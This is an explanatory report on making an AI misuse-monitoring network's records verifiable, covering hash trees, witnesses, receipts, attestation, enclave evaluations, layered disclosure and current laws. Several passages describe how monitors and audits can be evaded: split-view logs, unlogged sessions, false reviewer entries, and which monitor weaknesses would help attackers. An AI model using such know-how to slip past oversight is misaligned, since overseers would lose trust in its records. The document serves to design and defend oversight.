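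Deceit and honest error need different remedies. Penalties work against deceit, as do records that the organisation did not make or cannot alter. The agreement with Cruise combined a fine with annual reports to prosecutors, and counted in the company's favour that the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. Fines do little about honest errors, which nobody chooses to make, and may discourage people from admitting them. The remedies for those errors are a second search by people who do not share the first team's assumptions, and no blame for people who correct their mistakes promptly.

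Records can mislead without anyone lying if people avoid looking for problems. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The research found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, which let serious safety problems persist while companies followed formal procedures. A steward could similarly overlook problems by never asking how many flags its reviewers clear without reading. The remedy is to make someone responsible for asking, and to record what they looked for as well as what they found.

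### The case for self-reports

Speed is the strongest argument for letting organisations report on themselves. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents quickly, partly because it used an automated search and did not wait for outsiders. Its haste also made it miss a fourth. Moving fast was probably still right, since three organisations learned of a break-in sooner, but only because the company kept looking afterwards. A quick self-report should give a date for a second, slower search.

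Self-reports also draw on knowledge that outsiders lack. Only OpenAI could connect the Russian operators' chats with the fake research centre, and an audit team would not have found the link by reading the centre's website. Disclosures also let organisations learn from each other's failures. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists several failures that Anthropic disclosed about itself in August, including agents that had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. Such admissions are more credible than reassurances because a company has little reason to invent them. They are also the disclosures companies would stop making first if the response were harsh. Prosecutors seem to have recognised this in the Cruise case, where they gave the company credit for investigating itself thoroughly and publishing the findings.

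The law can make self-reports more reliable, since a company that lies to a regulator risks prosecution. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards have some legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what is reasonable and not just by what is common. In a 1932 case, a tugboat owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although few tugboats had one. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it. By the same reasoning, a steward that ignored a cheap and well-known safeguard could lose in court even if its competitors ignored it too.

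If the law punishes false statements but allows silence, a company's lawyers will advise it to publish less and to be vague. Cruise's omission was an offence partly because the rules required a description of what happened after the crash. No similar rule specifies what an AI company's misuse report must contain. A short list of compulsory fields would help, because a company that left one blank would have to explain why. The list could start with the date the misuse began, how the company discovered it, the versions of the safeguards in use and the number of sessions the company searched.

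Employees are another check, because they know what a report leaves out. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in the autumn and said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. His complaint was about the companies' culture, so it does not show that any published figure was false. But outsiders have good reason to ask for the records when the person who led the writing of the reports no longer trusts the organisation behind them.

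## Making records verifiable

To decide whether to believe a steward's records, outsiders need to know whether anyone has changed them, whether any are missing, and whether each was true when written. Cryptography is very good at exposing changes, but it exposes missing records only if they were once in the log, and it does almost nothing to expose false ones.

The table lists the main methods, with rough costs for the hypothetical steward and its 1,048,576 sessions a month.

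| Method | What it guards against | Cost | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash tree, which gives a whole log one short fingerprint | Later changes to any record | About 67 MB of storage a month, plus engineering time | Ready; in wide use for website certificates |
| Outside witnesses who countersign the fingerprint | A rewritten log, or different logs for different people | Little computing; the hard part is finding independent organisations | Working on a small scale |
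| Rapid copying of log entries to another machine | An intruder who erases the evidence | Logging machines run 9.5% to 15% slower | Open-source research software |
| Numbered receipts for users | Sessions that vanish from the log | About 13 MB a month for each member | Standard published in June 2026 |
| Matching the steward's log with members' logs | Missing sessions and stolen accounts | Members' staff time | Possible now, if members keep logs |
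| Accounting for computing power | Large hidden uses of the model | Part of audits that cost several million dollars a year | Research |
| Random inspection of running servers | Smaller hidden uses | About 25 hours of work for 150 checks | Possible now, if the steward cooperates |
| Protected whistleblowing | Omissions that staff know about | A confidential channel, plus any rewards | Possible now, if staff feel safe |
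| Hardware attestation | Servers running unapproved software | High for custom hardware | In use at Apple; small trials elsewhere |

### Hashes, chains and trees

A hash function turns any file, however long, into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. An outsider who has only the hash of a confidential record can therefore check, when later shown the record, that nobody has edited it since it was hashed.

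A hash normally reveals nothing about the record unless the record is short and predictable. If a record contains only a reviewer's decision to clear or confirm a flag, an outsider can hash both possibilities and see which one matches. The steward can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

Consider a log with four records:

1. A member runs a session.
2. The monitor flags it.
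3. A reviewer clears the flag.
4. An engineer makes the monitor less sensitive.

Call their hashes h1, h2, h3 and h4. In a hash chain, each link is the hash (H) of the previous link combined with the hash of the next record:

c2 = H(h1, h2)

c3 = H(c2, h3)

c4 = H(c3, h4)

If the steward later edits record 3 to make the reviewer look more careful, h3 changes, and so do c3 and c4. Anyone who wrote down c4 beforehand can detect the edit. But a chain is an inefficient way to prove that one record is in a long log. To confirm that the log contains the first of the steward's 1,048,576 sessions, an auditor would need the hashes of all the others, about 34 MB, and would have to recompute every link.

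A Merkle tree combines the same hashes in pairs:

a = H(h1, h2)

b = H(h3, h4)

top = H(a, b)

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the steward gives the auditor the record, h4 and a. The auditor hashes the record to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get b, and combines a with b. If the result equals the top hash that the auditor already holds, record 3 is in the log. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three records.

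Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Four records need two hashes and eight need three, so the steward's 1,048,576 sessions (2^20) need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A year's 12.6 million sessions would need 24 hashes.

A tree can also prove that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the top hash, a, when the log had two records. Once it has four, the steward supplies b, and the auditor checks that H(a, b) equals the new top hash. The check would fail if anyone had edited or removed either of the first two records.

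### Lodging the top hash with witnesses

These checks work only if the auditor got the top hash before anyone tampered with the log. If the steward has the only copy of that hash, it can alter one of the million sessions, recalculate 21 hashes in a fraction of a second, and present a log that passes every check. Kamimura's (2026) draft framework for records of AI decisions, *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, therefore suggests regularly publishing the top hash somewhere the operator can't control, such as a trusted timestamping service or a public blockchain.

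The steward could still keep two logs and show them to different parties, which engineers call a split view or equivocation. It might show the auditor a log that omits a large customer's 20 misuse sessions and show that customer the complete log. Each log would be consistent and every proof would check out, so the auditor and the customer would discover the deception only by comparing their top hashes.

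Witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness is an organisation that receives each new top hash, checks that the log has only grown since the last one it signed, and then adds its own signature. One honest witness is enough to show that nobody has rewritten the log, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, but ruling out a split view takes several. If readers accept a top hash only when at least N of M witnesses have signed it, two conflicting logs need N signatures each, so the number of witnesses that must have signed both is at least

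2N − M

With seven witnesses, the steward would have to corrupt three if the threshold were five, but only one if it were four.

Witnesses don't need to see any records, so a university, an insurer or even a competitor could serve as one without learning the steward's secrets. They would learn only how many records the log holds and when it grows. Because they don't see the records, they cannot tell whether the entries are genuine.

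The steward can still alter new records until it lodges the top hash, so it also has to choose how often to lodge it. With hourly lodging, about 1,460 sessions are open to undetected changes just before each deadline. Lodging the hash more often adds little burden.

A public specification, *tlog cosignature*, defines a common format for witnesses' signatures. Finding suitable witnesses is harder than running the software. According to an undated post by transparency.dev, trusted custodians around the world hold 15 purpose-built witness devices, but a single team, TrustFabric, operates the network. A steward should prefer witnesses that have no employer, funder or supplier in common.

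### Certificate Transparency

The best precedent is Certificate Transparency, the public record of website certificates. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site and not an impostor. Companies called certificate authorities issue them, and a careless or compromised authority can issue one without the site owner's permission. In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of fraudulent certificates. That attack prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

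Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed evidence that at least two logs have received it, which gives authorities a strong reason to log every certificate. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never ordered. An authority can still issue a bad certificate, but it is hard to hide.

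Owners still have to check the public logs for certificates they did not authorise. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service that Cloudflare runs to help devices find websites. Fina said it had made them for internal testing. All twelve were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, after outsiders raised the alarm. Cloudflare operates such logs and sells alerts based on them, but its own system did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, and it had not switched on alerts for all its domains because there were too many to review. It also mishandled two reports sent to its bug-reporting programme.

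Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had abused the certificates, and called the detection lucky. Unlike browsers, most programs that use the 1.1.1.1 service do not require proof of logging, so Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs without affecting those programs. A stewardship network should likewise expect that nobody will read its log or reject unlogged activity.

Certificate Transparency also shows that a log's cost depends heavily on its design. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, was spending close to $1 million a year on its original logs (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). These logs used large databases to answer each query individually. The newer design stores the tree as ordinary files that anyone can copy. The first log to use it costs about $10,000 a year to run (Ristić, 2025, *Waiting for Static CT Logs*).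 Many certificate logs hold over two billion entries, more than 150 times as many as the hypothetical steward would add in a year. Storage should therefore be among the smallest costs of a verifiable session log.

The newer logs also fix a problem with receipts. An old log could give a certificate authority a signed promise to add its certificate, usually within 24 hours, but several important logs missed that deadline. The newer logs reply only once the certificate is in the tree. A steward should likewise issue a receipt only once a record is in the log, because a receipt for a record that may never appear there is little better than a self-report.

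Making everyone depend on logs has drawbacks. Ristić points out that authorities cannot issue certificates if too few logs are working, and that five organisations run the logs holding most of the world's certificates. If a steward's model stopped answering whenever the log was down, an outage could interrupt a member's response to an attack. It would be safer to let sessions continue for a short, fixed period, store their records in two places, and add them to the log when it recovers.

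*CTng* (Kong, 2026) reports that even this mature system remains open to split views, because a dishonest log operator can maintain parallel versions of the log. A steward building a new system should include witnesses from the start.

### Intruders who reach the records first

A Merkle tree protects a record only once the record is in it. Investigators use logs of what happened on a computer to reconstruct a break-in, but Mishra and Sekar found in *Sealing the Window* that logging systems in common use are highly susceptible to tampering. New entries wait in the computer's memory before they reach safe storage, and an intruder who gains full control quickly enough can erase them, including the entries that describe the break-in.

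Their defence, WinSeal, sends entries to a separate, locked-down server, leaving an intruder less than 10 milliseconds to erase them. This slows the computer by 9.5% on average. An optional feature attaches a code to each entry, calculated with a secret key that the system uses once and then destroys, so an intruder who alters an entry cannot produce a matching code. With both features on, the slowdown is 15%. Two earlier systems with similar codes made the same kinds of work more than ten times slower.

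The tests used programs that generate unusually many log entries, so ordinary servers would probably slow down less. The software is free and runs on standard versions of Linux, though an organisation would want to test it on its own machines before relying on it.

WinSeal protects an honest organisation against an intruder. If the steward controls both the computer and the separate server, one of its own administrators could alter the copy. For an audit, the server should therefore belong to someone else, such as the insurer that chose the auditor. The steward can encrypt the entries so that the insurer can store them but not read them.

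### Standards for records of AI use

If a steward invented its own format for these records, outsiders would need special software to check them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). In June 2026 the group published its first standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues.

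The standard generalises Certificate Transparency to signed statements of any kind. An organisation signs a statement and sends it to a logging service. The service checks the signature and its own published admission rules, adds the statement to a log that can only grow, and returns a receipt. The receipt contains a proof like the one for record 3, which anyone can check offline. If the statement is confidential, the organisation can submit only its hash. It can also register the same statement with several services.

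The hypothetical steward could register its monitor's settings every time they change. If it registered a change that made the monitor less sensitive, it could not later deny the date of that change. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that organisations can withhold some or all of their statements, and that registering a statement proves who made it but not that it is accurate.

The standard also lets a logging service whose signing key is stolen roll its log back to a point before the theft. This is a sensible way to recover from a real theft, but a dishonest service could invent one to drop awkward entries. Witnesses who kept the earlier top hashes would at least know how much the service had removed.

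SCITT is ready for experiments, but some of its specifications are unfinished. According to the IETF's page *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, by late November 2026 a companion document on how software should communicate with a logging service was with the editors awaiting publication. The IETF's steering group was due to consider a further receipt format on 17 December. The same page lists 39 related documents, many of them proposals for recording what AI agents do. Most are individual submissions that the IETF has not endorsed.

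Kamimura's VAP, also an individual proposal, describes how to combine SCITT, attestation and existing signature formats so that an outsider can check which AI system made a decision, when, and from what inputs. It defines no new technology. The current draft dates from July 2026, has the status "informational" and expires on 22 January 2027.

VAP is meant to guarantee more than the standard it builds on. Kamimura writes that auditors should be able to use Merkle proofs and consecutive numbering to prove that they have received every record. These methods can prove that nobody has removed a record from the log and that no number is missing, but they cannot reveal a session that never received a number. The draft also gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the European Union's logging rules, which the EU has postponed.

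Two of Kamimura's practical suggestions are useful regardless. The first is that records that must stay checkable for decades may need signatures that can withstand quantum computers. American standards for such signatures have existed since August 2024, and the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December make the need for them more pressing. The second is to put only hashes in the permanent log and keep the contents elsewhere, so the steward can still delete personal data when the law requires it.

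Logging only hashes would also help with members who don't let the steward keep their sessions. The steward could hash each session while processing it, log the hash and discard the text. The member would keep a copy. An auditor who later gets the text from the member can check that it matches the hash. If the member has deleted some sessions, the auditor will know which ones.

### Finding sessions that never entered the log

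Numbered receipts are the simplest protection against omission. At the end of each session, the steward gives the member a signed receipt with a consecutive number, the time, the session's hash and the 20 hashes that prove the session is in the log. The member's software can check every receipt automatically. An average member would store about 13 MB of hashes a month. If a session later disappears from the log, the member can use the receipt to prove it was there.

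Receipts work well when the member wants the steward to keep the record. But an employee who has misused the model has no reason to complain about a missing record, and will probably throw the receipt away. Numbering receipts consecutively helps a little, because honest members hold the neighbouring receipts and a gap will show. But no gap appears if an engineer at the steward helps the employee by running the session without a number.

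**Reconciliation with members' logs** catches a different kind of misuse. Each member keeps its own record of the sessions its staff started and compares it with the steward's. A session missing from the steward's log suggests that the steward has lost or removed a record, while one missing from the member's log suggests that an outsider is using the member's account. If an intruder had spread the 100 misuse sessions evenly over the 50 members' accounts, each member would find two sessions that its staff never started.

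The comparison has to be exact. If one session in a thousand fails to match for innocent reasons, such as a dropped connection, each member will have about 21 mismatches to explain, and the intruder's two will be easy to miss. Matching by receipt number removes most of the innocent mismatches. *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* describes a similar change that Cloudflare later made to its certificate alerts. It began comparing the public logs with its own list of certificates it had issued, so that customers hear only about unexpected ones. Reconciliation will still miss an intruder who works from inside a member's own network, because both logs will contain the session.

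Neither method can find a service that the steward has kept entirely out of its records, such as an unlisted 51st member. An auditor can look for one through compute accounting, which Brundage and colleagues define as systematically tracking computing power to verify that a company used it as described. The auditor adds up how long the steward's chips ran, subtracts the time the logged activity should have taken, and asks the steward to explain any large remainder.

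The calculation is too coarse to detect small omissions. If an average session uses two minutes of one chip's time, the logged sessions account for about 35,000 chip-hours a month. The 100 misuse sessions would take a little over three chip-hours, and an unlisted member of average size about 700, or 2%. An auditor who can estimate the total only to within 5%, or about 1,750 chip-hours, would miss both but would notice a large secret training run. Brundage and colleagues say that compute accounting is technically hard to do well, and that less thorough audits will probably have to take claims about computing power on trust.

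Random inspection suits an omission the size of that unlisted member. The auditor picks a server and a moment without warning, chooses one of the sessions running there, and asks for its log entry. If the unlisted member accounts for about 2% of all sessions, the chance that 150 such checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^150 ≈ 95%

At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 25 hours. The auditor has to know about every server, though, and the steward could leave some off the list. Purchase records, electricity bills and invoices from cloud companies can help expose missing ones. Inspection would do little to find the 100 misuse sessions because they are far too rare.

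Employees may know about omissions that an auditor would not think to look for. For example, the engineers who set up and maintain an unfiltered copy of the model for a favoured customer know that it exists. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for employees to report withheld information, and rewards for doing so. Reports should go to the auditor, because a manager may have ordered the omission. Paying rewards only after the auditor has confirmed a report would discourage false accusations.

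Staff may still fear for their jobs, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn. A verifiable log could reduce their risk, because an employee could give the auditor a record's number and hash without taking any confidential text out of the building. The auditor would request that record from the steward under the audit contract. If the steward produced an altered version, its hash would not match the one the employee gave.

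### Hardware attestation

Attestation gives outsiders a way to check the software that writes the records. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, is a well-documented example. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original 2024 design, which works roughly like this:

1. Apple publishes a hash of each version of the server software in a log that can only grow, and releases the software itself for researchers to inspect.
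2. When a server starts, its security chip measures the software, in effect by hashing it, and allows only software that Apple has signed.
3. The server sends this measurement, signed with keys rooted in the security chip, to the user's phone.
4. The phone compares the measurement with the public log and encrypts the request so that only servers running listed software can read it.

In October 2024 Apple released tools that let researchers inspect each version of its Private Cloud Compute software, check the log for consistency and run the software in a simulated server, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024).

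Apple uses attestation to show that its servers, which lack even a general-purpose logging system, do not keep users' data. A steward would instead want to prove that every session leaves a record. It could publish server software that will not release an answer until the session's hash is in the log. An auditor would examine that software once, and members' computers would refuse any server running different software. An engineer could then not skip a record on those servers without changing the software, which would change the measurement that members' computers check.

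Users still have to trust Apple, which designs the chips, certifies the servers and writes the phone software that checks them. Researchers can examine the server software, but they may miss flaws, and Apple publishes only part of its source code. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days after logging a new version to release it for inspection, so a bad version might run for weeks before outsiders could study it.

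Physical access is a bigger problem for a steward. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker may defeat the protection on a few servers, and tries to prevent that attacker from picking out a particular user's requests. It photographs components in high resolution before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors the checks at the data centre. These measures guard against intruders and tampering by suppliers. In an audit, the suspect may be the steward itself, which owns the building and can spend months working on one machine. The auditor would at least need to be present when the servers arrived and seal them independently.

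A signed measurement from one server is also not evidence about any other server. The steward could run an attested service that keeps accurate records for its 50 members while running a copy of the model in another building that keeps none. Encrypting the model so that only attested servers could load it would help only if nobody had kept an unencrypted copy.

Outside Apple, attestation for large AI models is still at the trial stage. Brundage and colleagues describe tests that OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using the security features of Nvidia's H100 chips to protect both sides' secrets during an evaluation. The tests covered only small systems not in commercial use. A steward could start by attesting its logging servers, which are much simpler than the machines that run the model. Apple points out that Intel and Amazon already offer specialised attestation.

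### Records that were false when written

Suppose a reviewer clears a flag without reading the session and writes "authorised penetration test" as the reason. If the steward hashes the entry, adds it to the tree and has seven witnesses sign the top hash, every check will succeed even though the reviewer invented the reason. The written report in which Cruise left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian would also have passed. The extra checks might even do harm if readers take a valid signature as a sign that somebody has confirmed the contents.

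A steward can reduce false entries by having software record facts that people would otherwise report about themselves. The reviewing tool can log how long a session was open, and attestation can show that nobody has modified the tool. A reviewer could still open the session without reading it, and only a second person who reads the same session can judge whether the recorded reason was right.

Logging an entry promptly also makes some lies harder. A reviewer who has to give a reason on the day doesn't yet know whether a victim will come forward, and cannot go back and write a more convincing reason if a hospital reports a break-in three months later. If the steward's staff discover an honest mistake, they can add a correction that refers to the original entry. Investigators then have both versions and their dates, so they can ask what the staff learned in between.

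## Publishing findings safely and acting on them

A steward with good records still has to decide who may read them. The usual compromise between secrecy and openness is layered disclosure, which gives each audience only the detail it needs to do its job.

### Who should see what

The steward can sort its information by how much each item would improve an attacker's odds. In the auditor's test with 200 planted cases, the monitor caught every case of three kinds of attack but only 60% of the fourth. An attacker who picks one kind at random and uses it in five sessions has about a 1 in 400 chance of getting all five past the monitor, compared with about 1 in 100 for an attacker who knows which kind the monitor misses most often. Publishing the rate for each kind would make the first attacker four times as likely to succeed, while publishing only the overall rate of 90% would not reveal which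 kind to use.

| Item | Help to an attacker | Public | Members | Regulator | Board | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers admitted, refused and expelled | Almost none | Totals | Totals | Totals and reasons | Totals and reasons | Every file |
| Monitor test results | Little in total, a lot by kind of attack | Overall rate and range | Overall rate and range | Rates by kind | Rates by kind | Every test case |
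| Audit scope and limits | Little | All | All | All | All | Writes them |
| Settings of filters and monitor | A lot | Date of last change | Date, and likely effect on their work | On request | Summary of changes | Full history |
| Open weaknesses | A great deal until repaired | Number and age | Any that expose them | Serious ones at once | Serious ones, with repair dates | All |
| Session records | A great deal | None | Their own | In an investigation | Case summaries | Samples, under controls |

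Members get less information than they might expect because one of them may be behind the 100 misuse sessions. The board needs the least flattering figures because it can pay for repairs. It should hear that the monitor flagged 180 of the 200 planted cases, and that reviewers acted on only 153.

Stating an audit's limits helps attackers slightly. If the auditor reports being unable to read sessions at ten members, an intruder learns that such members exist. The auditor can leave out their names but still has to state how many there are.

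Publishing the details of a weakness is safer after the steward has repaired it. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days before they publish a flaw, and an auditor could set a similar deadline. If the steward misses it, the auditor should announce that the repair is overdue and send the details to the regulator, since publishing them would mostly hurt the members.

### A statement the steward could publish

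Suppose that over the past year 71 organisations applied, and that the steward's reviewers wrongly cleared ten of November's 90 real flags. The steward could then publish this:

> Over the past year, 71 organisations applied to use the model. The steward admitted 52, refused 19 and later expelled two, leaving 50 members. In November they ran 1,048,576 sessions. The monitor flagged 1,138, and reviewers confirmed misuse in 80. The true number is probably higher, because both the monitor and the reviewers miss cases. An outside auditor, chosen by an insurer and paid by the members, ran 200 simulated attacks. The monitor flagged 180 (90%, with a range of 85% to 93%), and reviewers acted on 153 (76.5%, with a range of 70% to 82%). Real attackers may do better. The auditor could not read sessions from ten members, which run about a fifth of all sessions, because the steward does not keep their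 content. The steward is withholding the monitor's settings, the results for each kind of attack and the details of three open weaknesses, all of which the auditor has seen. The steward last changed the monitor on 4 October and will withdraw these figures if it changes the monitor again.

Several shorter phrases would sound better and mislead:

- "Our monitor stops 90% of misuse." The monitor flags sessions and does not stop them, the attacks were simulated, and reviewers acted on 76.5%.
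- "More than 99.99% of use is legitimate." This is true, but it would still be above 99.9% if misuse were ten times as common, and a single session can be enough to break into a hospital.
- "We found no misuse at our other members." Nobody could read the sessions at ten of them.
- "Independently audited." Readers will assume that the audit covered everything, and cannot tell who chose the auditor.
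- "Withheld for security reasons." The steward should name the kind of information it is withholding and who has checked it.

### Structured transparency and its five guarantees

Even with layered disclosure, the auditor still reads other people's sessions. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to reduce how much anyone has to see. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces predetermined rules about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it.

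Three problems make such rules hard to enforce. Once someone hands over a copy of information, they lose control of it (the copy problem). People often can't share one fact without revealing others, as when a driver's licence that proves someone's age also shows their address (the bundling problem). An inspector who sees everything becomes another party who could misuse it (the recursive oversight problem). Giving an auditor the steward's sessions would raise all three problems, and the auditor's office would hold a list of unrepaired flaws in 50 organisations' software.

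The paper breaks the solution into five guarantees, which work unevenly for the auditor of a steward.

**Input privacy** means processing information without seeing it, as a postal service carries a sealed letter. The auditor's software could run on all 1,048,576 encrypted sessions and return only a count, such as how many involved a system outside the member's written scope. This works well for anything software can decide, but it fails for hard cases such as whether an alarming trial attack was authorised, which only a person who reads the session can judge.

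**Output privacy** means that nobody can work backwards from a result to the information behind it. Suppose one malicious employee at a bank ran all 100 misuse sessions, leaving the bank with about 111 flags. If the auditor reports 1,138 flags in total and 1,027 among members other than banks, and the network has only one bank, any reader can subtract to find the bank's 111. Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding a measured random error to each figure. An error of a few flags would hide a single session, but hiding a whole member would take an error of about 100, almost a tenth of the total. It would be simpler never to publish a breakdown that isolates one member.

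**Input verification** means knowing that the information came from the right source. The auditor needs assurance that the sessions are the steward's real ones and that none are missing. Numbered receipts and witnessed hashes provide this for sessions that entered the log. OpenMined blames the lack of this guarantee for the refusals Hugging Face received.

**Output verification** means confirming that the auditor ran the agreed test correctly. A second auditor could run the same software on the same sessions, or the hardware could sign a record of the program it ran, but neither method helps verify a person's judgement.

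**Flow governance** determines who can change the rules. The steward, the auditor and a members' representative might each have to approve any new search of the sessions, so that none of them could look for a competitor's code alone. The representative should not be able to veto a search aimed at their own employer.

Together, these guarantees could let an auditor use software to check nearly every session and read only a few hundred. They don't ensure that the rules are good. Trask and colleagues warn that people can use the same tools to enforce a harmful arrangement, and a steward could use them to keep an auditor away from the sessions that matter.

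### Trials inside secure hardware

Model evaluators have a similar problem. A company doesn't want to hand over its model, and the evaluator doesn't want to reveal the test questions because the company could train on them. A secure enclave can solve this by encrypting everything a chip holds in memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it, and using attestation to show which software it is running.

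*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a trial that OpenMined ran in 2024 with Anthropic and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Each side supplied a fake version of its secret so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real secrets. After both sides had reviewed and approved the code, a secure enclave received the model and the questions, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

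The small trial used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret one, and five rows from a biology dataset as the questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, but moving the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Most of the time went on reaching agreement, which faster chips will not shorten. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the trial missed its main goal because neither side had a real secret to protect.

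The 2026 pilots with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite met that goal. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that AVERI used questions no model had processed, and that Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own secret questions in a second test. Each party could also hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts used only approved functions that cannot send data out of the enclave.

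The announcement of the pilots, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), claims that such tests "eliminate" the old compromise between exposing the questions and exposing the model. The technical report is more careful. AVERI accepted some of Google's code unseen because it was too hard to rewrite for inspection, and outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that it matched the published source.

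Most importantly, an enclave protects its user only if the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against them. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that checked the enclave's signature, so AVERI still had to place considerable trust in Google. An auditor would be in a stronger position if the steward rented computers from an unrelated cloud company.

The test also ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, while the largest models need many. Spreading a model over many enclaves creates new risks, since the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations to inform voluntary standards.

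For limiting misuse, enclaves are probably most promising as a way to test filters. The auditor could run the 200 planted cases against the steward's filter inside an enclave, so that the steward never sees the cases and the auditor never sees the filter's rules. Both could then publish the overall result, and the auditor could reuse the cases next year.

### The RUSI framework for evaluators' access

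Giving evaluators more access than an enclave allows creates further security risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) categorises these risks for a taskforce that RUSI convened. Hurel and colleagues published the framework in May after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project, which covers closed models but not access by government regulators.

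The framework has seven categories of risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about its training to build a similar one
- manipulation of the model itself
- jailbreaks
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after the evaluation ends

Any of these can lead to harmful use. One example of exposure came in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the complete model appeared on a public file-sharing network.

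A matrix then shows these risks as low, medium or high for eight kinds of access. The ability to rewrite a model's internals has the worst ratings overall, but even sending ordinary questions is rated high for jailbreaks. Access to evaluation results, which matters most for publication, is rated high for accidental exposure and medium for jailbreaks, because results can reveal known weaknesses and defences. That supports withholding the monitor's catch rate for each kind of attack.

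For each risk, the framework lists technical, procedural and contractual controls and assigns them to the developer or to both sides. To guard against stolen credentials, it recommends hardware keys, monitoring for unusual activity and a duty to report breaches. Credentials should expire automatically when an evaluation ends. Evaluators who discover a dangerous ability should tell the developer within a fixed number of hours, and good-faith researchers should get legal protection in return. Hurel and colleagues also want common terms for levels of access, shared security standards, and regular updates as evidence accumulates.

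The matrix's ratings are the taskforce's indicative judgements, and many of its examples come from ordinary security breaches, so it works better as a checklist than as a measure of risk. It also has no column for the harm of too little access, so a developer could apply every control while showing an auditor almost nothing. Hurel and colleagues do acknowledge that restrictions can stop evaluators from finding problems.

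### Secret rules and public ones

Stewards and governments also have to decide whether to publish the rules they enforce. The American threshold for "covered" models, for example, depends on classified tests.

Test questions lose their value once developers have seen them. Trask and colleagues cite one study that found strong signs of leaked questions in about half of the 31 models it examined, and another that found a leading company had tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best score. Publishing a threshold also encourages people to stop just short of it. Many of Gujarat's false pollution readings were just below the limit.

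But a company that doesn't know the rule cannot plan for it or show that officials misapplied it. Officials could treat two rivals differently without anyone noticing, and outside experts cannot point out a badly chosen threshold. Cryptographers have long assumed that an enemy will learn how a system works, so they keep only the key secret. By the same reasoning, a monitor that fails once someone knows its rules is weak anyway, because a patient attacker can discover those rules by trial and error.

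The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of information. The US tax authority publishes the rules for what people must pay but keeps secret the formula that helps it choose which returns to audit. A steward can similarly publish what counts as misuse, the grounds for refusal or expulsion, and how to appeal, while keeping its monitor's settings and test cases secret.

By that division, the American threshold should be public because it determines which companies' releases the government reviews. Evidence from Gujarat supports this, since false readings fell sharply under the new audit system even though the limit stayed public. Publishing the threshold might reveal which abilities worry the National Security Agency, but a general description would reveal much less than the test tasks would.

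### What the law requires

No American law yet governs how a stewardship network publishes its findings or acts on them, but California, New York and the European Union all impose duties on the developers of the most powerful models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
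| Publication | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework | A summary of training data; signatories of the code of practice also publish safety summaries where necessary |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which the code defines as 2 to 15 days |
| Outside checks | No compulsory audit; large developers disclose the role of outside evaluators | No compulsory audit | The code expects outside evaluators in most cases; the AI Office can test models itself |
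| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

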